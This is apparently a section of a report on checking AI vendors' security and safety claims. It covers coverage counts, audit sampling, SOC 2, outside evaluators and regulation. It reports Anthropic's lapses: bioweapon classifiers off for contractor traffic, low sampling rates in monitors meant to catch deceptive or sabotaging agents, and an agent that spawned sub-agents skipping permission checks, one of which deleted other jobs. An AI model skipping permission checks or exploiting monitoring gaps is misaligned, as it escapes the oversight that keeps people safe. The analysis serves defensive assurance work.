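A planted input might have caught a fault in the filters for Anthropic's training data. The filters were meant to remove certain transcripts of AI misbehaviour, because a model may learn to imitate what it reads. In its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company admitted that staff had misconfigured the filters, which had removed none of these transcripts "for several model generations without anyone noticing". A marked document placed in the raw data would have passed through the filters. This test would not have solved another problem, which was that people had copied some of the transcripts before their publishers added the marks that tell developers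 to exclude them.

A check that never finds anything also needs to be tested. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped routinely reviewing its training data for conflicts with the principles it sets for Claude, because the review had found nothing beyond what other checks caught. A later run on a sample flagged nothing. The data may well have been fine, but mixing in a few known bad examples beforehand would have shown whether the review could detect a problem.

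Each result then goes into a log designed to reveal edits. The testing system signs the result so that others can check who produced it and whether anyone has changed it since. An outside service adds the time, so the vendor can't backdate a missed test. Each entry also includes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If somebody alters Tuesday's entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in Wednesday's. A vendor that controlled the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, so it should send the latest one to an outsider each day.

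Anthropic has begun signing all its internal token traffic. (Tokens here are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not the access tokens stolen from Drift.) The signatures have revealed one fault, which the company called extremely rare and benign. This is better evidence that the check works than an unbroken series of passes, because it shows that the check can detect a fault.

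Finally, the vendor decides when evidence becomes too old to count. For a daily test, 48 hours is reasonable, since it allows for one missed run. After that, the status should automatically change to "unknown" instead of staying green until somebody looks. Some changes, such as a new model version, should invalidate the evidence immediately.

One day's entry for the calendar assistant could then look like this:

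| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No server running the assistant can connect to any address except the calendar service |
| Test | From each server, connect to the calendar service (should work) and to an outside address the vendor owns (should fail) |
| Inventory | 212 servers on the cloud provider's list |
| Tested | 209 |
| Passed | 209 |
| Coverage | 98.6% |
| Result | Fail, because three servers have no result |
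| Signed | 14 March, 02:10 |
| Lapses | 16 March, 02:10 |

Without the inventory, the same entry would show that 209 out of 209 servers had passed. The three missing servers might be idle or might serve the vendor's largest customer, so someone has to find out which.

### How long faults stay hidden

If a control is equally likely to break at any time and stays broken until a check finds it, the fault goes unnoticed on average for half the interval between checks. That is about 182 days for an annual check and 12 hours for a daily one. In the worst case, the fault goes unnoticed for the whole interval.

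A frequent test is valuable even if it often misses faults. If a daily test detects a fault only half the time, the average delay in detection rises from 12 hours to a day and a half, which is still about 120 times shorter than with a perfect annual check.

Auditors partly make up for long intervals by looking back through records, usually a sample of them. Suppose an auditor picks 25 days of the year at random, and the control was off for 15 days in a row. The chance that none of the 25 falls in the outage is

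(350/365) × (349/364) × … × (326/341) ≈ 34%.

| Length of outage | Chance that 25 random days miss it |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 70% |
| 15 days | 34% |
| 30 days | 11% |
| 60 days | 1% |

The chance of missing an outage depends heavily on how the auditor picks the days. An auditor who picked 25 consecutive days in the middle of the year would have about an 89% chance of missing a 15-day outage. Software can check all 365 days, so a vendor with an automatic record doesn't need to sample. Sampling still makes sense for work that people do, such as deciding whether an employee needs access to customers' files.

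These figures measure whether a control was running. To show its effect, vendors often report that a number of attacks all failed. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that 300 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 failures put the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate at about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks approximates this limit, so a vendor would need about 3,000 attacks, all of them failures, to claim a limit of 0.1%.

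The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Nasr and colleagues found that a defence can stop nearly every attack on a fixed list and still fail against attacks adapted to it. The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts are 10 attacks, each in 30 slightly different wordings, the evidence is closer to that from 10 attempts, and the upper limit is about 26%.

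Automated attackers make this kind of evidence go out of date faster. Anthropic built a system to attack the company's biological-weapons filters and compared it with outsiders who had tried to beat the same filters for rewards between April and September 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the reward programme had taken weeks to months. The filters were therefore weaker than months of human attempts had suggested.

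Grzelak and colleagues explain why a few good test results prove less about a model than about ordinary software. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and testing a sample of inputs can't rule out a hostile input that nobody tried. They suggest checking the model's inputs and outputs with a layer of ordinary software, which engineers can test separately and predictably. They also suggest having another AI model judge the answers, which makes it practical to test thousands. But an attacker may fool the judge too, so a vendor should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

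### Tools from ordinary software

Software companies have already built tools for some of this work, and two of the best known deal with how a program was built. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers inserted their code into the company's product during the build, the step that turns source code into finished software, so customers received a malicious update with a genuine signature.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for preventing this. The service that builds a program also writes a statement, known as provenance, that identifies the source code, the service and the fingerprint of the finished file. At the first level, the statement only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build instructions, so a programmer who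 tampers with those instructions can't forge the statement.

A related tool called in-toto covers more of the process. A project's owner lists the required steps in advance, such as review, testing and packaging, and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of what went in and what came out. A customer's software can then check that the right people did every step and that nobody swapped a file between steps.

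Both tools work for the code around an AI model, but less well for the model itself. Someone who doubts a program's provenance can sometimes rebuild it from the source code and compare the results. Repeating the training of a large model would be very expensive and probably wouldn't produce identical weights. Provenance for a model therefore mostly records which data and code the developer says it used. Grzelak and colleagues recommend keeping a tamper-evident record of every dataset's source and contents. They also warn that some file formats for model weights can hide code that runs when someone opens the file. The Safetensors format avoids this by storing only the weights and a description of them.

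NIST publishes the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a common format for describing controls, the systems they protect and the results of assessments. If the vendor of the calendar assistant published its daily results in OSCAL, a bank's software could compare them with those of its other suppliers, and staff would not have to compare PDF documents by hand. Using OSCAL does not ensure that a vendor's claims are true.

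FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in 2025. It moves from long written descriptions towards "key security indicators", which providers should check automatically wherever possible. One indicator is whether all users log in with a method that resists phishing. This is close to what Opet asked for, but providers write their own checks, and a check on "all users" covers only the users on the provider's list. The indicators are also about the cloud service, including its logins and encryption, and don't measure what a model does when somebody fools it.

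Hardware attestation lets a customer check which software a remote computer is running. Opet mentioned the underlying technology, confidential computing, as an existing solution. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses it for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone.

1. Apple puts the fingerprint of each software release for its servers in a public log, to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove them unnoticed.
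2. When a server starts, a security chip measures the software it is loading and signs the result.
3. The phone compares the signed measurement with the public log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching measurement can read it.
4. Apple also publishes the software, so researchers can look for flaws or for code that keeps users' data.

Apple therefore can't secretly run special software for one person's requests unless it breaks the chip's protection. In 2025 Google announced a similar system called Private AI Compute, and Meta announced one called Private Processing for WhatsApp. These systems provide the strongest evidence of the kinds described here, because customers' devices check it on every request and send nothing if the check fails. But the published software may have an undiscovered flaw, and someone with physical access to the server may be able to attack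 the chip.

| Tool | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA | Which source code and build service produced a file | That the source code is safe |
| in-toto | That approved people or systems did each step in order | That they did it well |
| OSCAL | Nothing by itself; it makes claims easy to compare | That the claims are true |
| FedRAMP 20x indicators | That particular settings passed a recent check | That the list of systems was complete |
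| Hardware attestation with a public log | That a server is running published software | That the software has no flaws, or that the model behaves well |

Anthropic is developing a related check for the model. Its prototype examines output from live systems to confirm that a specific set of weights produced it. This could reveal that someone had replaced the model with an altered copy, but not that someone had manipulated the correct model into producing something harmful.

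### Sampling at Anthropic

The August 2026 Risk Report also includes unusually detailed coverage figures for Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use. AI models read a share of this traffic afterwards and look for agents that deceive their users, weaken security or sabotage their tasks. The table here is simplified from one in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In extended thinking, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

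| Internal traffic | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking from the most common agent software | All |
| Other output with extended thinking and signs that the model used tools | 5% |
| Requests and output in which a common coding agent might do something with real consequences | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

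It makes sense to read more of the traffic in which an agent can do damage, but a sampling rate of 0.2% is very low for catching a single incident. If the monitor picked requests independently, an agent that misbehaved over 100 requests would have about an 18% chance of having at least one of them sampled, and it would take about 350 requests to reach an even chance. According to ai.rud.is, the break-ins during hacking tests that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

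A problem in the sample may not reach a human reviewer. A second stage discards likely false alarms, and staff then read about 50 cases a week. thezvi noted that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true alarms. A vendor should therefore measure how much bad behaviour the whole process catches. If the first stage catches 90% of bad behaviour and the second keeps half of that, only 45% reaches staff, who may misjudge some of it.

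Gaps in monitoring also make an incident harder to explain afterwards. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company was not monitoring, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record of what it did.

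On 31 August Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It aims to have comprehensive, central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027. "Most" is a weaker claim than the earlier percentages, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the monitoring now covers the cluster in this incident.

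### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's blocking classifiers are programs meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. They are more a safety measure than a security one, but any control could fail the way they did.

AI developers pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the results in training. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers had protected none of this contractor traffic on its platforms between May 2025, when it first launched models with these safeguards, and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) cites the report's figures of roughly 50,000 people with access and about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, which are more useful to a would-be attacker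 than choosing between two prepared answers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled of the two kinds of attacker in Anthropic's policy.

The cause was a single flag, meant only for internal use, that traffic on these platforms carried. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so nothing reached the staff who review such cases.

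The gap lasted so long because only one of the four claims, the one about coverage, was false. The classifiers existed, they were switched on for the public products, and Anthropic had good evidence of their effect from outsiders who tried to beat them. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, had a section on universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of forbidden requests, but contractors didn't need a jailbreak to get around the classifiers. thezvi similarly wrote that if he heard somebody had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them.

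The useful inventory for measuring coverage would have been every exchange that the model servers handled, since no contractor could talk to Claude without using one of those servers. A coverage count based on the company's list of risky places wouldn't have helped, because the February report, as Anthropic later admitted, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". More frequent checks of the public products wouldn't have helped either, however well the checks worked.

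The count that would have revealed the gap has three steps:

1. Each day, count the exchanges handled by the model servers, grouped by the platform they came from.
2. Count the exchanges on which a blocking classifier recorded a decision, grouped the same way.
3. Divide the second number by the first, and investigate any platform below 100% unless someone has approved an exemption.

The contractor platforms averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day over eleven months, or about 133 million in total. Their coverage would have been 0% on the first day. Vendors need to measure coverage separately for each platform, because a company-wide figure could have hidden the problem. If Anthropic had handled 20 billion exchanges over the same period (an invented figure), the contractor platforms would have accounted for less than 0.7% of them, and total coverage would still have been above 99% if all the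 others were covered.

Step 2 works only if the classifier records every decision, including "harmless". A log that contains only flags looks the same when the classifier is off as when nothing is wrong. Even so, the lack of flags was suspicious here, because some people on these platforms were paid to try dangerous requests. Anthropic's later search found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, or about 25 a week on average. The real classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, and the attempts probably came in bursts, but months without a flag should have made somebody ask whether the classifiers were working.

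Two checks that take less effort would probably have worked as well. One is to send a harmless test phrase through each platform every day. The other is to count the people whose traffic carries the internal-use flag, since 50,000 contractors hired through outside companies would have stood out.

Anthropic investigated by having another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the period. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same systems, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's limits. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because the conversations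 were mostly short and building a weapon would probably take weeks of sustained help.

That conclusion is probably right, but the review was least thorough where a careful attacker would have hidden. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a role testing the model's limits would have been enough. Transcripts from that role are among the 378, and staff read about 8% of those. If five of the 378 had been real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. A few people could have read the other 348 in a few days.

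The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts. A vendor that deletes its records quickly to protect privacy could not have found out what happened. Keeping transcripts creates a risk, however, because attackers could steal them.

Contractors caused a second incident on the same platforms, and Anthropic's own controls again didn't detect it. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had used a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. The response time was excellent, but a vendor that reports only that figure leaves out most of the period in which customers were exposed.

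Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so buyers can't tell whether other developers have had similar gaps.

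## Judging a vendor's claims as a buyer, auditor or regulator

A buyer can rarely test a vendor's controls, so it has to rely on the vendor's answers, on auditors the vendor hires, and on whatever the law makes the vendor disclose. A buyer with only a few hours also needs to know where to start.

### Four questions, in order

The buyer should first find out what harm the product could cause if something went wrong, because that determines how much the other answers matter. Suppose a company with 200 employees is considering the calendar assistant. The answers in the middle column sound reassuring but would be hard to disprove, while those in the right column are specific enough to check.

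| Question | An answer that settles little | An answer that settles something |
|---|---|---|
| What data and authority does the product get? | "We follow the principle of least privilege." | "It can read and change each user's own calendar. For colleagues it sees busy times only." |
| Which launches did security stop, and which went ahead on an exception? | "Every product passes a security review." | "Four of last year's ten launches missed the gate. We held one. One exception is still open, and it affects this product." |
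| Which controls have current evidence? | "We test our controls regularly." | "Last night's test covered 209 of our 212 servers. The block on outside connections last failed on 3 May, and our own test caught it." |
| What happens if a control fails? | "We will notify you promptly." | "We will tell you within 24 hours which data thieves took. You can cut off our access yourself, and we delete your data within 30 days if you leave." |

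The buyer can check the first answer without the vendor's help. When an administrator connects the assistant, the buyer's email service lists the permissions the assistant is requesting. If they include every mailbox, the buyer can turn the product down and skip the remaining questions. If they cover only busy times, an hour on the other questions is probably enough. The buyer should also ask which other companies will receive its data, since the developer of the underlying model is often one of them.

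Few vendors will give a small customer a full year's record of held launches. The customer can more realistically ask for the record of one launch, including any exceptions, and should choose the launch itself because the vendor would pick one that went smoothly. A vendor that claims to have granted no exceptions in a year of frequent launches probably reviews launches too loosely or keeps poor records. But a buyer that rejects every vendor with an open exception will be left with vendors that don't disclose theirs.

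For the third question, it helps to ask when a control last failed and who noticed. A vendor that says "never" may simply not be looking. Customers can gather some of the evidence themselves if the vendor gives them logs. In SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase's Patrick Opet's letter at RSAC hit a nerve*, Amir Khayat, the chief executive of the security company Vorlon, reported an analysis of 70 popular online business services. Only 45% met Vorlon's baseline for logging. About 40% couldn't distinguish a person from a connected program, so a thief using a stolen token might look like an ordinary employee to the customer. Nearly half required an extra licence or a request to support staff before customers could see any security logs. Vorlon sells security for such services and set the baseline, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

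A promise of notice does little for a customer unless the contract specifies what the notice must contain. Salesloft's first notice to Drift customers, for example, didn't mention stolen tokens. A better clause would require the vendor to list the affected accounts, the dates and the kinds of data taken, and to send a correction if the first notice turns out to be wrong. Even a 24-hour deadline starts only when the vendor knows about the theft. A customer with its own alarm for unusually large exports might have detected the Drift theft days earlier.

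The customer should also be able to revoke the product's access without the vendor's cooperation, and should test this at a quiet time, before an emergency. The test can also show what would stop working if the customer left the vendor, such as its meeting rooms. Exit terms need to cover the return and deletion of data, including copies held by the vendor's suppliers.

### What audits and certificates examine

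Most vendors would rather send a certificate than answer these questions individually. This saves both sides time, but the common certificates differ in what they cover and for what period.

| Assessment | What it examines | Period | Who does it, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the vendor's controls are suitably designed and in place | One date | An accounting firm; the vendor pays |
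| SOC 2 Type II | The same, plus whether the controls worked during the period | Usually 3 to 12 months | An accounting firm; the vendor pays |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a system for managing the risks of its AI, such as policies, named responsibilities and impact assessments | A three-year certificate, with yearly checks | A certification body; the vendor pays |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor's own answers to a questionnaire | When the vendor answers | The vendor assesses itself |
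| STAR for AI, Level 2 | The questionnaire plus an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | As for ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body; the vendor pays |

SOC 2 is the report American software buyers ask for most often. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote its criteria. A SOC 2 report must cover security, but the vendor chooses which systems it describes and whether it also covers availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. The Cloud Security Alliance created STAR for AI and based its questionnaire on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix.

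A buyer should read past the auditor's opinion on the first pages. An auditor can give a favourable opinion even though some tests failed, and a table further back lists the failures. Another part lists duties that the auditor assumed the customer would perform, such as removing the accounts of former employees. Reports also commonly leave out the vendor's own suppliers. If the maker of the calendar assistant leaves out the developer whose model it uses, the buyer gets no evidence about that developer and has to ask for a separate report.

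Even a good Type II report is old by the time most customers read it. Suppose one covers all of 2026 and comes out in February 2027. A customer who buys in November 2027 is reading about controls as they were between 11 and 22 months earlier. If a control broke on 2 January 2027, no report would show it until February 2028. Opet objected to this delay.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows that a company manages AI risks in an organised way, but the assessor doesn't attack its products. A vendor could assess the risk of a permanent token for every mailbox, record that it accepts the risk and keep its certificate. A buyer couldn't learn from any of the assessments in the table how often a hostile email can fool the assistant. These assessments are most useful for ruling out vendors that have no security process.

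### When the assurance itself fails

The vendor pays for almost all of these assessments, and the people who rely on them usually see only the result. In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower alleged that this arrangement had failed badly at Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing such audits.

According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower DeepDelver alleged that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended. Controls allegedly counted as effective even though evidence was missing for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. DeepDelver also claimed in *Delve* that Delve hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures its customers had never put in place. Delve denied the claims. It said that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final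 opinions, and that the alleged pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates.

These remain allegations, and Delve's point about templates is plausible because companies often start from a standard policy. But IANS Research estimated that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real controls or testing.

A buyer can guard against this problem whether or not Delve did anything wrong. It can check that the accounting firm has a licence, then email the firm directly to confirm that it issued the report. It can also ask the vendor for one original record from the middle of the observation period, such as the access review for June. A vendor with a genuine Type II report should be able to find it quickly.

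A large bank that receives reports from hundreds of vendors can also search them for identical descriptions and results at unrelated companies. A small buyer with only one report could not see this pattern.

Buyers are also partly to blame. If they ask only whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report, the vendor has a strong incentive to hire the fastest and cheapest auditor. Careful auditors then struggle to charge more for better work, because buyers don't distinguish their reports from careless ones.

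### Evaluators inside AI companies

The developers of the most capable models have started to give outside evaluators access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the nonprofit said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and had not had enough access for a proper audit.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It published both its original and updated reviews and explained the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed after Anthropic agreed to revise the report.

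The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in was harder. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the work took six days over three visits, and the researchers received more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information. The researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

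They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redacting. This is more troubling than the redactions, because readers can't detect a softened criticism the way they can notice a missing passage.

In September Amodei and Altman both promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. Negotiations over the details were tense, and Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR, described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI followed on 16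 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

| Evaluator | What it can reach | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with offices, company hardware and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk staff use; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
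| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff on a pre-approved list | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

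A buyer learns little from the claim "we have embedded evaluators" because the terms vary so much. Anthropic uses three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. The top tier adds access like an employee's. In October, only METR had that level of access. At the end of November, Johnson reported that METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had "employee-like access". Either Anthropic had greatly widened access in six weeks or the phrase had come to mean less. A buyer should ask which tier each evaluator is in.

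#### Who chooses and pays

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and the least independent. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture may well do careful work, but it would have a lot to lose by falling out with Anthropic.

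Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. It said it would prefer pooled or government funding. METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It still depends on those companies for future access.

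American bank supervision shows how pooled funding could work. National banks pay fees to a federal regulator, which hires the examiners and assigns them, so no bank chooses its own. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

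Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs after the July incidents. Six people each reading one run every five minutes, eight hours a day, would need about 245 working days to get through them. Evaluators therefore have to use AI for much of the reading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote after the Hugging Face investigation that the output of the AI agents doing the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

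#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics mostly say that OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, pointed out that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR article. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

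Apollo's agreement shows why the list matters. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but a worried employee may know about something that left no record. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

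In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the four organisations good choices. He was glad that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the terms didn't meet Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

For a bank, what these evaluations cover matters even more than their independence. OpenAI's assessors are studying whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, which is a sensible privacy protection but probably prevents the team from checking how well Anthropic protects a customer's files. A bank that has uploaded its loan documents still needs a SOC 2 report and answers to the four questions.

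Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims that a developer makes. An evaluator with an employee's access could test a security claim such as "no account has permanent access to customers' files" in the same way. This would probably take much less time than Apollo needs to judge a model's intentions.

### What the law requires

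Some of the duties on AI vendors bind them, and others are promises that they can withdraw.

| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding on makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Secure design and defaults, free security updates, rapid reports of exploited flaws |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Binding on their developers | Adequate protection of the model and the computers that hold it; reports of serious incidents |
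| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act | A stated security goal, with protections to match |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding on banks and other financial firms | Contracts that cover incidents, audits and exit |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers of the most capable models | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow |
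| US federal supplier attestation | Optional for agencies since January 2026 | A signed statement about secure development |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Independent evaluation, among other measures |

#### Europe

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making Opet's first two requests law. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, from 11 September 2026 makers must report severe security incidents, as well as any flaws that attackers are using. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must then sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must normally supply security updates for at least five years. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide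 turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is a version of strict priority, and a court can decide what counts as one. The ban will be difficult to apply to AI agents because the Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions, and prompt injection could easily meet that definition. Regulators will have to decide whether limiting what an agent can do after a successful injection deals with the vulnerability or only reduces the damage.

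Many AI products will also fall outside the Act. It covers an app that customers install, and the maker's own servers if the app needs them to work. It generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a web browser. So whether the Act covers the calendar assistant could depend on whether the vendor also offers a phone app.

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. Those whose models pose what the EU calls systemic risk must protect them adequately against theft and tampering. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can do that. Signatories must state which attackers their security should withstand, including outside criminals and insiders. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it excluded its most sophisticated insiders from the attackers it aimed to withstand, so a regulator comparing ASL-3 with the code would have to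 ask which insiders it still covered. Signatories also agree to report a serious breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about it. The code calls for outside evaluators to get "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice, and companies are now settling it in private negotiations.

For a bank with European business, the Digital Operational Resilience Act may matter most. Since January 2025 it has required financial firms to put audit rights and exit plans into contracts for technology that supports their critical functions. A bank in Frankfurt can therefore tell a reluctant vendor that the law won't let it sign without these terms, while a dentist's office buying the same product can't use that argument.

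#### The United States

The federal government used to make its suppliers sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. Under the Biden administration's rules, an agency whose supplier couldn't sign needed an extension from the White House budget office to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The Trump administration first dropped a plan to add the statements to federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026 the budget office ended the requirement.

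OMB called the Biden-era software security rules "unproven and burdensome" in its memo rescinding them, and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Steve Lipner, now at SAFECode, disagreed about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, because a company with a mature security programme would produce most of the necessary records anyway. SAFECode's main complaint was that the attestation statement covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework.

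OMB's rescission of the Biden-era software security memoranda probably weakens security only modestly, because the form that suppliers signed was just their word and didn't show that any control worked. But a supplier who knowingly lied on the form risked prosecution, and the same form was used for every agency. According to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), agencies can still use it, and they must still validate their suppliers' security based on their own risk assessments. If each agency now writes its own questions, suppliers may face more paperwork.

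California has moved the other way. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights, and to follow what they publish. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That makes it riskier to break a promise quietly, but not to withdraw one publicly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The law doesn't require developers to let outside auditors check their claims. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, proposed a public registry in which auditors would have to enrol and a way for people to report misconduct. A registry would help a buyer check whether an auditor is who it claims to be, which is the basic question the Delve allegations raise.

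The White House accord made independent evaluation one of its four measures, but Reuters noted that the one-page text didn't explain how the evaluations should work. OpenAI now presents its four assessors partly as a way of keeping that promise.

States can also sue. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California still has to prove its case. If it goes to trial, a court could compel OpenAI to produce records that no evaluator has been able to demand.

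### Should customers reject unsafe integrations?

Whether a company should follow Opet's advice to refuse integrations like the calendar assistant's depends on what it would lose in a theft and whether the vendor offers a connection with less access. An example with invented numbers compares the choices.

If the assistant saves each of 200 employees 15 minutes a week for 46 weeks a year, the time saved is worth $138,000 a year at $60 an hour. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the token. A version that sees only calendars and busy times keeps 80% of the benefit.

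| | Ordinary company | Law firm with secret client files |
|---|---|---|
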